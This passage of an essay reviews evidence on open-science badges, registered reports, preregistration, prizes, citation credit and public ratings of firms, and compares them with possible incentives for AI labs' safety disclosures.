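The BMJ Open team needed three minutes on average to confirm that a dataset was there and would open. Hardwicke's team spent 213 hours checking a few paragraphs of results in each of 25 articles, or about eight and a half hours per article. Checking every empirical article this way, at the rate Psychological Science published them in 2014 and 2015, would take roughly 1,900 hours a year, about one full-time job. A journal can afford to pay someone to do this, but it is too much work for volunteers to do in their spare time. Similarly, checking that a lab's system card reports a test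 takes much less time than repeating the test.

The journal may have been reluctant to check its badges closely. *Is Open Science More than a Brand?* (2025), a post on the blog Replication Index, argues that badges reward journals as well as researchers, because a journal with many badges looks more credible. The blogger helped to create a rival journal with an open review process, and so has a stake in the argument. Even so, an organisation that gains prestige from the badges it awards has little reason to look for undeserved ones.

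*Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* reports three experiments in which participants saw badges that scientists had earned, badges that the scientists had not earned, or no badges. Among 270 student teachers and 250 social scientists, badges affected trust as expected. Among 257 members of the public, the results did not support the idea that an earned badge raised trust above the level with no badges. So a badge can improve a scientist's standing with colleagues, who are the people most likely to assume that someone has checked the badge.

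### From voluntary badge to routine check

By 2019 the open data badge had a different problem, because so many articles had one. When all 14 articles in an issue have the badge, readers can no longer use it to tell which authors took more care.

Simine Vazire took over as editor of *Psychological Science* on 1 January 2024, and the journal retired all three of its badges. It had awarded 844 badges through 2022, according to APS's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*. Eric Eich, the editor who introduced them, had meant them as an interim incentive. Authors could also earn the preregistration badge with a vague plan, and they often departed from the plan without telling readers.

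The journal now treats openness as the default, as it announced in the editorial "Transparency Is Now the Default at Psychological Science". Authors must include a research transparency statement, and the journal provides *Research Transparency Statement tools* to help them write it and to help editors check it against the policy. After an editor conditionally accepts a paper, a separate group of Statistics, Transparency, and Rigor editors checks its openness and tries to reproduce its results, according to the current Psychological Science submission guidelines. Tom Hardwicke, who had led the audit of the first badges, became head of this group, as APS announced in *Vazire Outlines Goals for Transparency, Diversity in Psychological Science*.

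The journal still offers one reward, a new Computational Reproducibility Badge for authors whose results these editors can reproduce independently within a reasonable time. Authors can no longer earn credit merely by declaring that their files are sufficient. The badge resembles the R mark that Biostatistics introduced 15 years earlier.

Psychological Science could make this change because it controls publication, which authors badly want. An outside group that gives badges to AI labs cannot block the release of their models. It could copy the new badge if labs gave it enough access to repeat their tests, but it could not impose the underlying requirement.

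A funder has similar power over the researchers it pays. Aligning Science Across Parkinson's, for example, requires its grantees to share their data, code and protocols, and to send their draft papers to its staff. The staff check each draft, partly with automated tools, and send back a list of what the grantees still have to do.

Thibault, Cobb-Lewis and colleagues, in *A Funder-Led Intervention to Increase the Sharing of Data, Code, Protocols*, followed 102 articles published between January 2024 and April 2025. Authors had deposited 21% of new datasets when staff first saw a draft, and 88% by publication. The share rose from 15% to 72% for new code, and from 22% to 78% for new laboratory materials, which authors have to register.

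These rates are far above the 39.4% of articles that reported open data at Psychological Science in early 2015, but the comparison overstates what the funder achieved. There was no control group, and some authors would have deposited their data before publication anyway. Others may have put off depositing until staff told them exactly what to do. Thibault and colleagues also work for the organisation that manages the programme, and they counted deposits without testing whether anyone could reproduce the results.

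Even if the results are considerably overstated, the change within the same papers is striking. These researchers had accepted the funder's terms from the start, yet their first drafts mostly fell short of them, so a written policy had not been enough. The workflow added a named person who read the draft and listed the missing items while the researchers could still fix them. The badge schemes rarely offered that kind of help, which doesn't require compulsion. A group that rates AI labs could also comment on a draft system card if the lab was willing to share it.

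### Evidence on open science reforms as a whole

The evidence is thin for badges and for other reforms meant to make research easier to reproduce or replicate. In *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, Dudda, Kormann and colleagues (2025) screened more than 36,000 records for tests of any such reform. They found 105 studies in 86 articles and called the evidence "remarkably limited".

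Only six of the 105 studies were randomised. Thirty had no comparison group, and another 27 compared groups at a single point in time, which cannot establish what caused a difference. Nine studies examined rewards, all of them badges. The largest group, 49 studies, examined policies of journals, funders and governments.

Researchers judged their own results positive in 60 studies and negative in only one. Dudda and colleagues suspect that researchers may have selectively published their successes or interpreted them too favorably. Their review did not grade the quality of individual studies, and its search ended in August 2023, before Psychological Science retired its badges.

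Like the first badge study, 90 of the 105 studies measured something expected to improve reproducibility, such as data sharing or fuller reporting. The other 15, including two of the nine badge studies, directly measured whether results could be reproduced or replicated. The most notable gap the reviewers found was the lack of studies testing whether sharing data makes research more reproducible, even though that is the main reason for awarding badges for it.

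## Registered reports and preregistration

A registered report offers authors a far bigger reward than a badge, since the journal commits to publication before the results exist.

### Two rounds of review

Cortex, a journal on the brain and behaviour, began offering registered reports in 2013. *The Past, Present and Future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2021) describes how the format works. Chambers has a stake in the format's success, since he edits registered reports at Cortex and several other journals.

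At stage 1, before collecting data, the authors send the journal their research question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. They usually have to justify their sample size and say which results would lead to which conclusions. Reviewers can ask for changes to the design before the study begins. If the editor approves the plan, the authors receive in-principle acceptance. They then normally deposit the approved plan in a repository, sometimes under a temporary embargo, and run the study.

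At stage 2, the authors submit the full paper. Reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan and whether the evidence justifies their conclusions. They can't reopen debate about the methods or reject the paper because the results are dull. Authors may add analyses they thought of later, as long as they label them. The editor can still reject the paper if it fails a quality check specified in the plan, such as a check that participants received the intended treatment. According to the guidelines in PsychOpen's *Registered Reports*, a journal may also withdraw its acceptance if the authors depart too far from the plan.

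Plans can change with the editor's approval. Baldwin (2023), in *Misaligned incentives in mental health research*, recalls receiving in-principle acceptance and then losing access to the dataset she had proposed. She wrote a new plan for a similar dataset, and the journal reviewed and accepted it.

Researchers could cheat by running the study first and submitting the "plan" afterwards. Authors have to certify that they haven't done this, so it would be fraud. It would also seldom work, according to Chambers and Tzavella, because reviewers and editors usually ask for at least minor changes to the design, and nobody can change the design of a finished study.

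### What the promise is worth

Cortex rejects about 90% of ordinary articles, but only about 10% of registered reports at stage 1 and none at stage 2. Chambers and Tzavella give these figures informally, and the two groups aren't directly comparable, since researchers willing to write a detailed plan may be more careful than most. Authors whom Cortex rejects can also try another journal. The format therefore raises an author's chance of ever being published by less than 80 points, but that is still a far larger benefit than a symbol on the first page.

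The social psychologist William Brady led a study that altered the social media feeds of 2,000 people for eight weeks. He called the choice of a registered report a "no-brainer", according to Research Information's *Nature expands Registered Reports to all research disciplines*. Before spending the time and money, his team knew that the paper would be published.

In-principle acceptance also removes much of the reason to manipulate the results, because the authors need only carry out the plan competently. Some temptation remains. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) found that both registered reports and ordinary articles tended to attract more citations when their findings were more positive.

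The main drawback for authors is that stage 1 review typically delays the research by several months, which is hard on anyone with a short contract. In clinical research, the journal and an ethics committee may both insist on approving the exact plan, so authors have to go back and forth between them. Some journals also require large samples. These requirements don't seem to shut out junior researchers, since PhD students and postdoctoral researchers were first authors on 77% of the 141 stage 1 submissions that Chambers and Tzavella examined at four journals.

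No group that rates AI labs can offer them anything comparable, because labs can publish without its permission. A lab could still commit to its evaluation plans in advance.

### Fewer confirmed hypotheses, better-rated methods

If journals and authors had been hiding failed predictions, registered reports should contain more of them. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) tested this by checking the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. The results failed to support the hypothesis in 56% of the registered reports and 4% of the ordinary articles.

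The 4% is hard to believe, whatever one thinks of registered reports. Researchers commonly design a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Even if every hypothesis were true, a fifth of such studies would miss the effect, as *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) points out about similar figures in sports science. Honest reporting would then show support for at most 80% of hypotheses, not 96%. On that assumption, at least 16 points of the 52-point gap must come from something other than the choice of hypotheses, such as unpublished failures, selective analysis, or predictions rewritten to fit the data. The cause of the other 36 points is open to dispute.

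The gap looks smaller in sports science. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, found support for 54% of the hypotheses in registered reports and 79% of those in ordinary articles from the same journals and years. But they found only ten registered reports, with 41 hypotheses in total. Hypotheses in the same paper often share participants and methods, so these provide less evidence than 41 separate studies would. When Tsai and colleagues counted only the first hypothesis in each paper, as Scheel's team had done, the figures were 70% and 86%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

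A higher rate of failed predictions shows that registered reports contain results that might otherwise have disappeared, but not that the researchers ran better studies. The best evidence that they did comes from a comparison led by Courtney Soderberg and Tim Errington, which the Center for Open Science described in *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). The team asked 353 researchers to judge 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers on 19 criteria. Half the comparison papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half were on similar topics in the same journals.

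Each reviewer read one registered report and one matched ordinary paper, in random order. They rated the question and methods before seeing the results, then rated the results and the paper overall. Registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria, and much higher on the rigour of the methods and analysis and on overall quality. The differences in novelty and in whether the findings would inspire new research were small enough that ordinary papers might actually be slightly better on both.

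These ratings suggest that the format changes how researchers do their studies as well as what they report. This is plausible because reviewers can fix a weak design at stage 1 but can only criticize it once the study is finished. However, the raters were judging papers, and a well-written plan may make a study look more rigorous than it was. The Center for Open Science also promotes registered reports, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

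O'Mahony matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary articles and found a similar pattern. The registered reports had fewer supported hypotheses, more open data and materials, and more signs of rigorous methods. There is also some evidence that outsiders can rerun their analyses more easily. Baldwin cites a study of 35 psychology registered reports with open data and code, in which 57% were fully reproducible, compared with 31% of ordinary articles in earlier work. Many journals require authors of registered reports to share data and code, which may account for some of the difference.

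### Authors choose the format

In all these comparisons, the researchers chose whether to submit a registered report. Careful researchers may prefer the format, and they might have reported their failures anyway. Others may save it for risky ideas because they know the journal will publish a failure. About half the hypotheses in published registered reports come from replications, according to Chambers and Tzavella, and people may be more likely to repeat a study if they doubt the original finding. Any of these tendencies would produce more failed predictions in registered reports, even if in-principle acceptance had no effect on anyone's honesty.

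Soderberg and Errington partly address this problem by using papers by the same lead authors. But this can't account for a researcher who submits the best-designed project as a registered report and the rest as ordinary papers.

A randomised trial could settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published one. The US National Science Foundation awarded the Center for Open Science $750,000 for a *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format*, to run from September 2022 to August 2026. The grant has supported two trials, but neither compares registered reports with ordinary articles.

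The first trial, which the Center describes in *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports*, recruits researchers who want early access to data from a survey of about 240,000 people in 22 countries. Anyone who wants early access must submit either a preregistration or a registered report, and those who join the trial let the Center choose between the two at random. The trial might show what a journal's review and promise to publish add to a written plan. It can't show how either format compares with having no plan, and participants may abandon the format they were assigned.

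The second trial, *The Registered Revisions Project*, applies in-principle acceptance later, at the revision stage. When reviewers of an ordinary paper ask for new data or analyses, some authors can have the paper accepted based on a plan for the extra work. By the end of May 2025, the pilot had randomised 24 manuscripts, of which five had reached a final decision.

In *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review*, Button, Clark and colleagues tested at BMC Psychology whether a trial of a related idea, results-blind review, would be practical. In this kind of review, reviewers assess a finished study without seeing its findings. The feasibility study had no control group. *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review of the psychology literature, reports that evidence on registered reports was still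 limited in June 2026. It also suggests that the benefits may depend on how well authors and journals carry out the process.

### Plans that nobody checks

Preregistration on its own is much easier, because a researcher uploads a plan to a public registry and no journal has to approve it or compare it with the finished paper. Psychological Science used to award a preregistration badge based on a form in which authors declared that a plan existed and could list any departures from it.

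*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined all 23 articles that earned this badge between February 2015 and November 2017. The articles relied on 38 plans. It excluded 11 because it was unclear which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details such as a sample size or a statistical analysis. That left 27 studies in 16 articles. Two studies followed their plans in every respect, one disclosed all its departures, and the other 24 (89%) had at least one departure that was not fully disclosed.

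| Part of the plan | Studies with no departure | Studies that disclosed every departure | Studies with undisclosed departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Rules for excluding data | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Many departures from a preregistered plan are harmless. One team had planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra one by mistake, and reported the mistake. A departure can also improve a study. Bennett and colleagues had planned to double-check a tenth of their data, found too many disagreements, and checked everything. But a researcher who waits to see the data before deciding which participants to exclude can turn a failed prediction into a success, and readers who see a preregistration badge will assume this didn't happen.

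Larger audits found similar results. According to Bennett and colleagues, Olmo van den Akker's team examined 459 preregistered psychology studies and found that 52% left out at least one planned hypothesis and 57% added one. Bennett and colleagues' own study covered 2,006 sports science articles from 2024, of which 201 were preregistered. Of the 134 preregistered articles that stated a hypothesis, 93 (69%) had a different one in the plan or none. Another 12 articles stated no hypothesis although their plans did, and in seven of those the results went against the planned hypothesis.

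Preregistration seems to have changed the published results only a little, because it left so much freedom to edit. The results fully supported the hypothesis in 45% of the preregistered sports science articles and 56% of the others. Selection could explain this 11-point gap at least as easily as it could explain the larger gaps for registered reports.

Reviewers could catch many of these changes by opening the plan, but they rarely seem to. Bennett and colleagues cite a study of 201 preregistered articles in the PLOS journals, which publish some of their peer reviews. Reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration in 18% of cases and discussed how it related to the paper in 10%.

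Registered reports have a check built into stage 2, but there is little direct evidence of how well it works. Psychologist Peter Clayson's team found 385 studies of the brain's electrical activity that had been registered in advance, 92 of which had led to published papers, according to The Transmitter's *Reexamining registered reports*. Only 15 of the 92 (16%) fully followed their plans, and on average the papers matched 60% of what was registered. Clayson thinks the mismatches come from busy researchers neglecting to report small changes, not from fraud. His sample mixes plain preregistrations with registered reports, so the 16% doesn't show how often either type is fully followed.

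Chambers and Tzavella list adherence to approved plans as an open question. Outsiders could not always check this, because in 2018 only half of 70 journals that offered registered reports required authors to make the approved plan public. By 2021, 87% of 213 journals either required this or published the plan themselves. The zero rejection rate at stage 2 may mean that authors keep to their plans, or that reviewers are reluctant to reject a finished study that the journal has promised to publish.

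### A valuable reward that few authors take

The European Journal of Parapsychology published registered reports from 1976 to 1992, two decades before mainstream science took up the idea. After Cortex adopted the format in 2013, it spread quickly, and more than 300 journals offered it by 2021. Authors were slower to use it. Only 94 of those journals had published a completed registered report, and the total was 591, or about two per journal offering the format. Some journals had adopted it too recently to have any finished studies, but in 2023 Baldwin still found only a handful of completed reports in mental health research.

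Plain preregistration has spread further in psychology than registered reports, reaching 43% of studies in four leading journals by one count that Bennett and colleagues cite. Authors evidently weigh the time required as well as the reward. They can upload a plan in an afternoon, while a registered report can hold up the whole project for months. Registered reports also suit some research badly, especially open-ended exploration in which each result determines the next experiment.

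Some institutions have tried to make the format more attractive. The UK's 2021 national assessment of research, which helps decide how much public money universities receive, named registered reports as a sign of rigour. In 2026 Nature, one of the most prestigious scientific journals, opened the format to every discipline it covers, after previously limiting it to cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences. Research Information reports that Nature will also consider large data-collection projects and comparisons of methods, which need not test a hypothesis. Far more researchers can now compete for a guaranteed place in Nature, but they must still wait for stage 1 review before starting their studies.

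## Awards, prizes and citation credit

A journal can offer a registered report to anyone with a good enough plan, but few researchers will ever win a major prize. A prize can therefore change a field only if it also affects people who don't win it. Almost every published researcher, by contrast, earns citations, and hiring and promotion committees already count them, so citation credit for shared data might fit easily into existing careers.

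### How topics grow after a prize

*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) covers 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. It counts a topic as prizewinning if a winner had published at least ten papers on it, which gave 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines.

Prizes may go to topics that are already growing, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Jin and colleagues matched each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline that had not won. In each of the ten years before the prize, the prizewinning and matched topics had statistically indistinguishable growth on six measures, including papers, citations and new entrants.

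The prizewinning topics and their matches began to diverge in the year after the prize. Ten years on, the prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers than their matches and attracted 37% more new entrants, nearly half of them scientists publishing for the first time. They also had 47% more of the discipline's most-cited scientists. However, about 40% of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their own matches.

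Topics grew more after a prize if it was for recent work or specific to one discipline. Prize money made less difference. Research funding doesn't seem to explain the growth, because among 2,853 topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, the number of grants stayed flat after the prize.

Jin and colleagues describe the link as non-causal, and they are right to be cautious. Experts on a prize committee may recognise a breakthrough before it shows up in counts of papers and citations. The breakthrough could then cause both the prize and the growth, and matching topics on their past growth would not reveal this.

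The study's definition of a prizewinning topic is also loose. It yields about four topics per award, and prize committees probably did not mean to honour all of them. Some of the topics' growth may therefore reflect the winner's fame or talent for choosing promising subjects.

A prize may also disadvantage other researchers. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that winners tend to move on to new topics, and that papers by close rivals who missed the prize receive fewer citations than expected.

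### Two randomised experiments with opposite results

Giving an award out at random is the surest way to learn what it does, but few award committees would agree to that. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) did this on the German-language Wikipedia, where volunteers write the articles and many newcomers soon stop contributing.

Each month for 11 months, Gallus and a group of experienced editors removed vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts from the list of newcomers. That left about 370 people, and 150 of them, chosen at random, received an award called "Edelweiss with Star". The winners got a picture on their personal discussion page, and their pseudonyms appeared on a public list. The award came with no money and couldn't help anyone's career.

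Of the 1,617 winners in the analysis, 42% were active again in the following month, compared with 35% of the 2,390 other newcomers. For edits to articles alone, the figures were 36% and 32%. The winners were still more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters.

This is good evidence that recognition alone can change behaviour. But Gallus measured whether people stayed, and didn't assess the quality of their edits. The award was also a surprise, so the experiment can't show whether people would work harder in the hope of winning it.

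*The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards* (Robinson, Gallus and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment in Californian schools, which found that awards can demotivate students. It studied 15,329 students who had attended every school day in at least one autumn month. In late January, a third received a surprise certificate for that month, a third received a letter offering a certificate for perfect attendance in February, and the rest received nothing.

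The surprise certificate raised absences in February by about 8%, or one extra day of absence for every 17 students. Offering a certificate in advance made no difference on average in February, but absences among students who got the offer rose by about 9% in March, after the chance to earn it had ended. Robinson and colleagues had predicted that both awards would improve attendance, and only 2% of the teachers they surveyed expected the surprise certificate to reduce it.

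They then tested two explanations. Students might take the award as a sign that their classmates attended less than they did, or that the school had not expected such good attendance. In an online experiment, 311 young adults imagined being students in one of the three groups and answered questions about both ideas.

| Result | No award | Offer of an award | Surprise award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real students: absences in February | Baseline | No clear change | 8% higher |
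| Real students: absences in March | Baseline | 9% higher | No clear change |
| Online participants who thought they had missed less school than classmates | 38% | 65% | 93% |
| Online participants' average rating of how far the school expected their attendance (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.30 | 4.60 |

The answers fit both explanations, but they came from adults imagining a situation, and nobody measured whether these beliefs led the real students to stay at home. Robinson and colleagues also found that the surprise award did the most harm among students with poor grades, who may have been the most willing to treat it as permission to miss a day. That analysis was exploratory and used academic records for only 42% of the students.

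The two experiments differ in many ways, but it seems especially important that Wikipedia's newcomers were volunteers, many of whom had little idea whether anyone valued their work. The students already had to attend school, so an award for attendance could suggest that they had done more than they needed to.

Awards may also affect people who don't win them. Robinson and colleagues note that in most earlier experiments with surprise awards for the best performers, the people who improved were those who had seen others win, apparently because they wanted to keep up. Publicity can matter too. Gallus cites a field experiment in which medals encouraged blood donation only if the organisers presented them in public.

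### Awards for open science

Nobody appears to have measured whether an award for open science makes researchers more open. The review by Dudda and colleagues found nine studies of rewards, all of them about badges.

Funders have started to offer prizes to encourage data sharing and reuse. Hahnel (2025), in *Are we ready to start rewarding researchers for open data?*, describes two American schemes. The DataWorks! Prize encourages researchers to propose new analyses of existing biomedical data. The NIH's S-Index Challenge invites proposals for a measure of how much and how well a researcher shares data, which later rewards could use. Hahnel gives no evidence that either scheme has changed behaviour.

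Hahnel, writing for the data repository Figshare, says researchers share data mainly because their funders require it. In Figshare's annual survey, researchers say lack of credit is the main thing stopping them from taking data publishing more seriously. Credit is therefore a plausible remedy, though researchers who complain about lacking it would not necessarily share more if they received it.

### How many citations shared data brings

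Citation credit needs no committee, as long as researchers who use a dataset cite the paper it came from.

In an early study, *Sharing Detailed Research Data Is Associated with Increased Citation Rate*, Piwowar, Day and Fridsma (2007) examined 85 papers on cancer trials that had measured the activity of many genes at once. Papers with public data received 69% more citations, after adjusting for the journal's standing, the publication date and the authors' country.

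The citation advantage of open data shrank to 9% (95% confidence interval 5% to 13%) in a much larger sample with more adjustments. In *Data reuse and the open data citation advantage*, Piwowar and Vision (2013) compared 10,555 studies that had collected the same kind of genetic data, adjusting for factors that included the number of authors, the authors' previous publications, their institution and the study's subject.

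Some of this gain probably comes from people reusing the data. According to the review *The academic impact of Open Science*, Piwowar and Vision found that 6% of citations came from papers that had reused the data. If a paper without public data receives 100 citations, a similar paper with public data should receive 109, and about 6.5 of those would come from reuse. Reuse could explain most of the extra nine. This estimate is rough because the 6% comes from a sample of 138 citations.

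Authors don't get credit for all the reuse, however, because researchers sometimes mention a dataset only by its catalogue number, which adds nothing to the original paper's citation count. Piwowar and Vision searched for these numbers and estimated that for every 100 datasets deposited, outsiders published more than 150 papers using them within five years. The reuse was spread over many datasets, and by a very conservative count, outsiders had reused at least 20% of those deposited between 2003 and 2007.

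Colavizza, Hrynaszkiewicz and colleagues covered many more fields in *The citation advantage of linking publications to research data* (2020). They classified the data statements in 531,889 articles from the publishers PLOS and BMC, and analysed three years of citations for the 367,836 articles that were old enough. Articles that linked to data in a repository received up to 25% more citations.

The average article in the collection studied had 1.13 citations after three years, so a 25% gain is less than a third of a citation. For articles in the journal PLOS ONE, the collection contained about 18% of the citations listed in a larger commercial database. If that share holds generally, the full gain is between one and two citations in three years, for work that can take days or weeks.

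In a follow-up, *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints*, Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues (2024) found a citation advantage of only 4.3% for articles with data in a repository. They suggest the difference from the earlier estimate may be due to their smaller and more uniform sample of about 122,000 articles, more than four-fifths of them from PLOS. PLOS requires authors to share their data, so using a repository may distinguish an article less there. The earlier results are consistent with this, since the estimated advantage at PLOS was about a third of that at BMC.

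The follow-up found no significant citation advantage for sharing code, but a 20.2% advantage for posting a preprint, a version of the paper made public before peer review. Posting a preprint takes much less work than documenting a dataset. If these estimates are roughly right, authors gain more citations from being read early than from letting others check their work.

The advantage may also be specific to certain fields. *Adherence to research data sharing practice in dentistry over the last decade* found no association between sharing and citations. *Does interdisciplinary breadth shape research data sharing and citation impact?* notes that much of the earlier evidence comes from the life sciences, prominent multidisciplinary journals and settings where open policies are well established.

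### Better authors may share more

These comparisons share a weakness, because papers with shared data could receive more citations even if nobody looked at the data. Well-funded groups can pay someone to prepare their data, and they may also produce more interesting papers. Researchers may also take more care with the data behind their best work.

Suppose strong groups and ordinary groups publish equal numbers of papers. Papers from strong groups receive 20 citations each and papers from ordinary groups receive 10, whether or not they share data. Strong groups share the data for half their papers, and ordinary groups for a tenth. Papers with shared data then average about 18.3 citations, and papers without it about 13.6. Sharing seems to increase citations by 35%, although it has no effect on them in this example.

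Researchers can reduce this bias by adjusting for the authors' past citations, as both of Colavizza's studies did. But an author's record doesn't show which of their papers are best. The fall from 69% to 9% in the genetics studies may partly reflect better adjustment, though the samples also differed.

Christensen, Dafoe and colleagues (2019), in *A study of the impact of data sharing on article citations*, used changes in journals' rules to try to separate the effect of sharing data from differences between authors who choose to share and those who don't. When a journal begins requiring public data, authors who would not have chosen to share must do so too. If sharing itself attracts citations, articles published just after the change should receive more than those published just before it.

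Christensen and colleagues followed 4,403 articles for up to five years and found no significant difference in citations between those published before and after 17 leading journals began requiring authors to share their data. One explanation is that many authors ignored the rules. After the change, the share of articles with available data averaged 35% and ranged from 0% to 83% across the journals.

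The team therefore looked more closely at two journals with stronger enforcement, the American Economic Review and the American Journal of Political Science. Fewer than a quarter of their articles had public data before the new rules, and about 70% did immediately afterwards. The team used the rule changes to isolate the effect of sharing data, and estimated that it brought an article 97 extra citations. This would nearly double the average article's total of about 100.

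That estimate is hard to accept at face value. With a standard error of 34, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 164. Citations to articles in these journals did not increase in the first five years, so the whole gain would have to come later. This is possible in economics and political science, where more than half of the citations a paper receives in its first 15 years come after year five. But the American Economic Review also began publishing more experiments and more work from the most prestigious universities around the time of the change, and either could have raised citations.

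These studies suggest that sharing data brings a small citation gain in some fields, mainly when others can reuse the data. The gain is too small and uncertain to explain why a busy researcher would start sharing.

Citation credit can also reward selective openness. Bertin and Nera (2025), in *Novelty, Consistency, Transparency*, argue that authors may publish data from studies that worked and leave out the studies that failed. The paper looks open and may earn extra citations, but the most important information is missing. Bertin and Nera present this as a risk and don't measure how often it happens.

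### What prizes for AI safety research can reach

Several organisations have offered prizes for research on AI safety. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, awarded $274,000 for proposals for getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. The Center for AI Safety later offered $250,000 in its SafeBench competition for new ways to measure the safety of AI models.

Prizes like these can bring people and attention to a neglected problem. They are specific to one field and reward recent work, the two features associated with the most growth in the study by Jin and colleagues. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that even small awards could help keep newcomers in the field. If more researchers then develop better safety tests, it will be cheaper for labs to test their models properly.

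Prizes take effect slowly compared with the pace of AI labs, which release several models a year. Five years after a prize, the winning topics studied by Jin and colleagues were only 17% to 30% ahead of matched topics that had not won, depending on the measure.

A research prize doesn't depend on what any company does with the research. An academic can win for a test that no lab ever runs, and a lab's safety team can win for a paper while executives release the next model on schedule, whatever the team's tests show. The prize may give the team more influence inside the company, but there seems to be no evidence on how often that happens or whether it has ever delayed a release.

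Even a million dollars in prize money would mean little to a large lab, so an award would have to influence it mainly through prestige.

A committee could instead give a prize for the release decision itself, for example to a lab that held back a model after a worrying test result. It would need internal records to judge the lab's motives, since a lab might also delay a model because it is short of computing power or wants to fix a fault that annoys customers. Without those records, the committee could reward the lab with the most convincing explanation for a delay, whatever the real reason.

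The school experiment suggests another danger. An award for something labs should do anyway, such as publishing a system card on the day of release, could make the practice look exceptional. Labs that won might feel entitled to do less next time, and others might conclude that nobody had expected it of them. An award for conduct well beyond the norm would carry less of this risk. If the award was public, it might also influence the labs that didn't win, since labs watch one another closely. But students and volunteers are very different from companies, and no experiment has tested such an award on an AI lab.

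### Citations to AI labs' technical reports

Labs often publish a technical report with a new model, and other researchers cite it. If citations rewarded openness, reports that disclose little should get fewer of them.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Researchers have still cited the report many thousands of times. It was the obvious source to cite for anyone who used GPT-4 in an experiment or compared another model with it.

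Meta's paper on Llama 2, published four months later, described the model's training in much more detail. It has also received many thousands of citations. Meta let people download the model, and many cited the paper because they had used the model in their own work, so the citations don't show that researchers were rewarding Meta for its openness.

These two cases show that a lab can withhold basic facts about a model and still get a great deal of academic credit, as long as the model is important enough. They can't show that disclosure has no effect on citations. Measuring that effect would require comparing reports on equally capable and equally available models, and there are few such pairs.

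Citation counts are an especially poor measure of disclosure about safety. The GPT-4 report included a long system card on the model's risks, but a citation count doesn't distinguish people who cite the report for those risks from people who cite it for the exam scores or just to name the model. A higher count also doesn't mean approval, since critics cite the reports they criticise.

Citations could be a stronger incentive to publish material that others can reuse, such as a lab's test questions, its scoring code or a dataset of model failures. Outside researchers who used the material would have a reason to cite whoever produced it, much as geneticists cite shared data. The credit would go mainly to the staff who wrote it, many of whom care about their academic reputations. But a lab would gain few citations by reporting that its own model had failed a safety test, unless others could build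 on the result.

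## How companies respond to public ratings

Badges, prizes and citations reward individuals, who may enjoy praise for its own sake. A lab is a company, and its executives must consider customers and investors before they pay for another test or delay a model. Public ratings of polluters, restaurants, surgeons and aid agencies therefore offer more relevant evidence of how organisations respond to praise and blame.

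### Polluters with bad ratings

KLD Research & Analytics was an American agency that rated companies' social and environmental records, mainly for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible firms. It later extended its ratings to many more companies. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) treated this expansion as a natural experiment because the newly rated companies had not asked to be rated.

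Companies with poor environmental ratings went on to improve more than others. An earlier version of the study, *Shamed and Able* (2007), covered more than 650 American firms and found that the biggest improvements came from poorly rated firms that could improve cheaply. A company facing a large cleanup bill may prefer to live with the bad rating. The study measured improvement by toxic emissions, which reflect what a company does, although companies report the figures themselves.

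Good ratings may have the opposite effect. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, in which firms with favourable ratings then performed worse. Perhaps they relaxed, as the Californian students seem to have done after a surprise certificate. Chance could also explain part of both results, because a firm rated in an unusually good or bad year will tend to return to its usual performance whatever its rating.

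Sharkey and Bromley (2015), who also used KLD's environmental ratings, argue that ratings can affect a company indirectly, depending on how many of its peers the agency rates. If so, ratings are promising for AI, because one scorecard can cover every leading lab.

### Restaurants with grades in the window

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards that showed a restaurant's hygiene grade in its front window. Before then, only about a quarter of the county's restaurants would have earned an A.

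*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurants' inspection scores rose after hygiene grade cards were introduced, and that customers paid more attention to differences in hygiene. It also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, and that customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not fully explain the fall. The study became famous for the hospital figures, which, unlike inspection scores, a restaurant can't improve just by tidying up for an inspector.

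The 20% fall in hospital admissions attributed to the cards disappeared when *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) added more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report, and improved the method. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grading began, so admissions there would have dropped afterwards even without the cards.

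For 16 years, the standard example of a rating that improved public health rested on a comparison that an outbreak had distorted. The rise in inspection scores is therefore hard to interpret. Kitchens may have become cleaner in ways that prevent little illness, or restaurants may have focused on what inspectors check. Inspectors may also have become more generous once they knew that a low score would hang in the window.

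### Surgeons who can choose their patients

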